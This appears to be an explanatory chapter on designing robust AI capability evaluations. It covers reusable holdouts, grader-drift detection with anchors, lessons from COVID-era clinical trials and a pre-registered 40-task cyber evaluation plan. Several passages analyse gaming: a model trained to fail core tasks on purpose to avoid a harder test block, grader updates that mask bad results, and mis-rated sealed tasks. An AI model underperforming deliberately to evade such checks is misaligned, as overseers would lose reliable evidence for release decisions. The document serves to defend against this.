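*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a reusable holdout, a hidden dataset that can be checked repeatedly. The analyst never sees the hidden data and can only query it through a program called Thresholdout, which compares the average on the open data with the average on the hidden data. If the two are close, the program returns only a confirmation. If they differ, it returns the hidden-data average with calibrated random noise added. The analyst learns very little about individual hidden items and so can't tune to them.

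When the analyst has overfitted, the averages on the open and hidden items differ. The number of questions the program can answer grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the number of times this happens grows no faster than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative, treats this limit on overfitting as a weakness. The guarantee also assumes that open and hidden items are random draws from the same source, so it protects against tuning but not against a change of threat or a capability jump.

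Forty tasks are too few for this method, because the noise would hide the differences the developer cares about. A second result from Dwork and colleagues is easier to use. If everything the developer has learned from the hidden set fits into k yes-or-no answers, the chance of being misled by the next test is at most 2ᵏ times that test's ordinary error rate. Suppose a custodian answers five questions of the form "did this version pass?" There are at most 32 possible combinations of answers, so a sixth test with an ordinary error rate of 0.1% would mislead the developer at most 3.2% of the time. If the custodian instead reports an exact score out of 40 each time, there are about 116 million possible combinations, and the bound is too large to guarantee anything. A custodian who has to reuse the same tasks should therefore report as little as possible.

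### Telling a changed grader from a changed model

A rule that reacts to scores can go wrong if the grader changes. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studies this problem for products that language models grade continuously. When the average score falls, either the product has got worse or the grader has become stricter.

Li's remedy is a fixed set of 200 responses, or anchors, that people have already scored. After every five new items, the current grader rescores one anchor chosen at random. The product doesn't generate these responses again, so changes to it can't affect them. If the gap between the grader's scores and the human scores shifts, the grader must have changed.

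Two betting tests run side by side. One checks for a drop in the product's scores, and the other monitors the anchors. If only the first test raises an alarm, the verdict is that the product got worse. If the anchor test also raises one, either before the first test does or within a set number of items afterwards (Li's "guard window"), the verdict is that the grader changed.

Li tried this on answers from AI assistants and on summaries, with 60 runs per condition. Each run was a stream of 1,200 items, and the change came after the first 300. The version update replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient. The stricter prompt had the same grader reserve top marks for flawless work, and in half of those runs the product got worse too.

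| What happened | Correct verdict, answers | Correct verdict, summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grader's version updated | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt, guard window of 50 items | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt, guard window of 300 items | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Only the product got worse | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Nothing changed | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |

(For the summaries with the wide window, Li's headline figure is 240 out of 240, but the detailed results list 120 runs.)

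A common industry practice is to repeat an ordinary test at the 5% level on the most recent data each time a new observation arrives. On the same anchors, this did much worse, raising a false alarm in 75% of the answer streams and 67% of the summary streams in which nothing had changed.

The first row of the table is weak evidence of correct attribution. The main test detects only falling scores, and a more lenient grader raises them, so there was little risk of wrongly attributing the change to the product. The stricter prompt is a better test of attribution. Success also depended on having enough anchors. With 50 anchors, rescored one at a time after every 20 items, the method detected the version update in only four of 60 runs on each dataset. In a separate test with an artificially harsher grader, the method with sparse anchors attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on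 answers, although only the grader had changed. Even with 200 anchors, detecting the update typically took about 500 items.

The developer's cyber tasks don't need this method, but the anchors would be useful for its refusal tests, which rely on a model grader. An evaluator with a week of access could simply have the grader score all 200 anchors at the start and again at the end.

Under Li's rule, if both alarms go off within the guard window, the verdict is that the grader changed, even if the product also got worse. A developer that controls the grader could therefore hide bad results by updating the grader when such results are likely. After such a verdict, an evaluation plan should require the old grader or a person to re-mark the doubtful responses before anyone dismisses the alarm.

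### How clinical trials handled COVID-19

None of these tools covers events that nobody planned for. In early 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted thousands of clinical trials at once. Patients couldn't travel to clinics, drug deliveries stopped, and some participants caught the virus.

The European Medicines Agency's *Points to consider on implications of Coronavirus disease (COVID-19) on methodological aspects* (2020) asked sponsors, the organisations responsible for trials, to record every departure from the protocol that the pandemic caused and the reason for it, so that they could later separate affected from unaffected data. Sponsors were to use pooled, blinded data to assess the pandemic's effect on the trial, judging whether it could still give an interpretable answer, not whether the drug seemed to be working. If an analysis carried any risk of revealing which group received which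 treatment, the sponsor had to specify it beforehand and leave it to people independent of the sponsor, under a monitoring committee.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) similarly advised sponsors to update their analysis plans before locking the database, according to Mezher (2020) in *FDA offers statistical guidance for trials impacted by COVID-19*. The agency warned that changes based on results by treatment group could introduce bias.

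Both regulators accepted that plans had to change, and focused on what the people changing them knew at the time. EMA's *Implications of coronavirus disease (COVID-19) on methodological aspects of ongoing clinical trials* notes that its advice can still apply to other major disruptions, such as the war in Ukraine.

Sponsors also had to decide what their trials were now measuring. Statisticians call the exact quantity a study is meant to estimate its estimand. *A four-step strategy for handling missing outcome data in randomised trials* makes clarifying the estimand the first step and lists its five parts: the population, the treatments compared, the outcome, how to handle events that interfere, and the summary measure.

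Van Lancker, Tarima and colleagues (2022), in *Estimands and their Estimators for Clinical Trials Impacted by the COVID-19 Pandemic*, work through a stylised two-year trial of a drug for a brain disease such as Alzheimer's. They describe three versions of the drug's effect, all without the lockdowns and supply problems:

- The effect in the patients the trial actually recruited, some before the outbreak and some after it.
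- The effect if the trial had recruited everyone in a world that had adapted to COVID-19.
- The effect in a world where the disease doesn't exist, which was the original aim.

A sponsor that changes nothing when the pandemic disrupts its trial implicitly chooses to count every disruption as part of the treatment. The resulting estimate depends on when the trial happened to take place, so nobody could design a new trial around it. *Statistical Issues and Recommendations for Clinical Trials Conducted During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Meyer, Ratitch and colleagues, 2020) recommends that most trials keep the original aim and estimate what would have happened without the disruptions. It also recommends that sponsors settle any change to the analysis before unblinding.

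The same exercise clarifies the hospital attack of August. The September model solved seven of the eight stolen-password tasks and 15 of the other 32. The original estimand is success on January's mix of threats, and the answer is 22 out of 40, or 55%. A new estimand could be success on the mix that attackers now use. If half of it involves stolen passwords, the answer is

0.5 × 7/8 + 0.5 × 15/32 = 67%

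which is still below the developer's threshold of 75%. If passwords make up 80% of the mix, the answer is 79%, and the model goes to vetted customers only. The decision flips at a share of about 69%. Anyone who has seen the two pass rates can therefore choose the outcome by choosing the share, so somebody who hasn't seen them should set it.

The advice to keep the original aim applies less well to AI evaluations. Regulators expected lockdowns to end and wanted to know how a drug would work afterwards, whereas a new method of attack usually stays in use. When it does, the release decision should depend on the new estimand, and the report should also give the original one for comparison with January.

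### The full plan for the 40 tasks

In January, the developer could file the following plan for its bank of 200 tasks. The plan adds to the earlier entry on tools, attempts and exclusions.

| Part | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Core | 30 of the original 40 tasks, all with a difficulty of about 0. Every model takes them. |
| Random share | A custodian draws ten other tasks after the developer has frozen the model: two at difficulty 0, three at 1, three at 2 and two at 3. |
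| Sealed block | 20 tasks with a difficulty of about 3. The custodian opens it if the model solves more than 90% of the core, which means at least 28 tasks, or at least seven of the random ten. |
| Pass rule | An estimated ability below 0.73 means general release, and anything higher means vetted customers only. A model that solves ten or more sealed tasks stays inside the company until its safeguards have passed an outside review. |
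| Looks | One after the first 40 tasks, to decide about the block, and one at the end. |
| Unlisted shocks | A panel that has seen no September results follows the procedure below. |

The custodian takes the random numbers from a public lottery held on a date named in the plan, so it can't keep drawing until it gets a result it likes.

If the September model has an ability of 3, it will solve at least 28 core tasks 99.6% of the time. It then takes the additional block, and the standard error of its ability estimate is about 0.26, compared with 1.01 for the original 40 tasks. If capability does not jump and the model's ability is near 0, it does not take the block, and the standard error is 0.23, only slightly above the original 0.21. Both standard errors are below the fixed hedge's 0.29, although a strong model now takes 60 tasks instead of 40. A model at the release threshold would solve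 28 core tasks only about 1% of the time.

The evaluators must report ability here rather than the raw pass rate. A model that solves 27 core tasks and five random ones passes 32 out of 40, or 80%. A much stronger model might solve all 30 core tasks, eight random ones and ten sealed ones, which is 48 out of 60, also 80%.

The random share also guards against deliberate failure on the core tasks. The developer wrote those tasks and could train a strong model to fail three of them, which would leave it with 27 and keep the block shut. But the developer can't know which ten tasks the custodian will draw. A model at ability 3 solves at least seven of those about 95% of the time, so the second trigger would normally open the block anyway. That trigger would rarely open the block by mistake, since a model at the release threshold has less than a 1% chance of solving seven or more.

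If something happens that the plan doesn't mention, the panel takes these steps:

1. It logs the event, the date and who reported it.
2. It decides whether the event disturbs the measurement, as an outage would, or changes the question, as the hospital attack did.
3. If the question has changed, it writes down the new estimand, including the weight of each topic, before anyone opens the September results.
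4. It may ask the custodian for more tasks from the bank on the new topic, drawn at random.
5. The evaluators report the original analysis and the new one, and the plan makes the new one decide the release.

If the results are already known when the event happens, the panel may still restate the question, but the new answer counts as an unplanned result, so it can be used only to tighten the safeguards.

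The panel can't be completely blind. Its members may know that the January model was good at password tasks, and the September model probably is too. A member who wants to block the release could guess that giving passwords a heavy weight will help do so. Including members with different interests, or using an outside survey of recent attacks, would reduce members' ability to steer the result but not remove it.

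### A manipulation the plan still allows

The sealed block is the easiest part of this plan to abuse. The developer wrote the block's 20 tasks in January and rated their difficulty at 3. No model could solve them then, so no results could contradict the rating.

Suppose the real difficulty of the 20 tasks in the block is 6. In September the model has an ability of 4 and solves all the core tasks, so the custodian opens the block as the plan requires. If the tasks had their stated difficulty, the model would solve about 16 of them and stay inside the company. Instead it solves about one and, under the plan, is released to vetted customers. The hash matches, the draw was fair and everyone has followed the plan. The low score on the hard tasks can even be reported as evidence of the model's limits.

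The random tasks give only a weak warning, because the two labelled 3 come from the same band of the bank and may be mislabelled in the same way. No one could prove bad intent either, because an honest developer can easily misjudge tasks that no model has solved.

The best protection is to have outside specialists write the sealed tasks, or at least solve a random sample of them in January and record how long each takes. The plan can also require more testing after a very low score on the block. If a model solves nearly all the core and at most one sealed task, the custodian draws another 20 tasks from the middle bands, and the model stays inside the company until they are scored.
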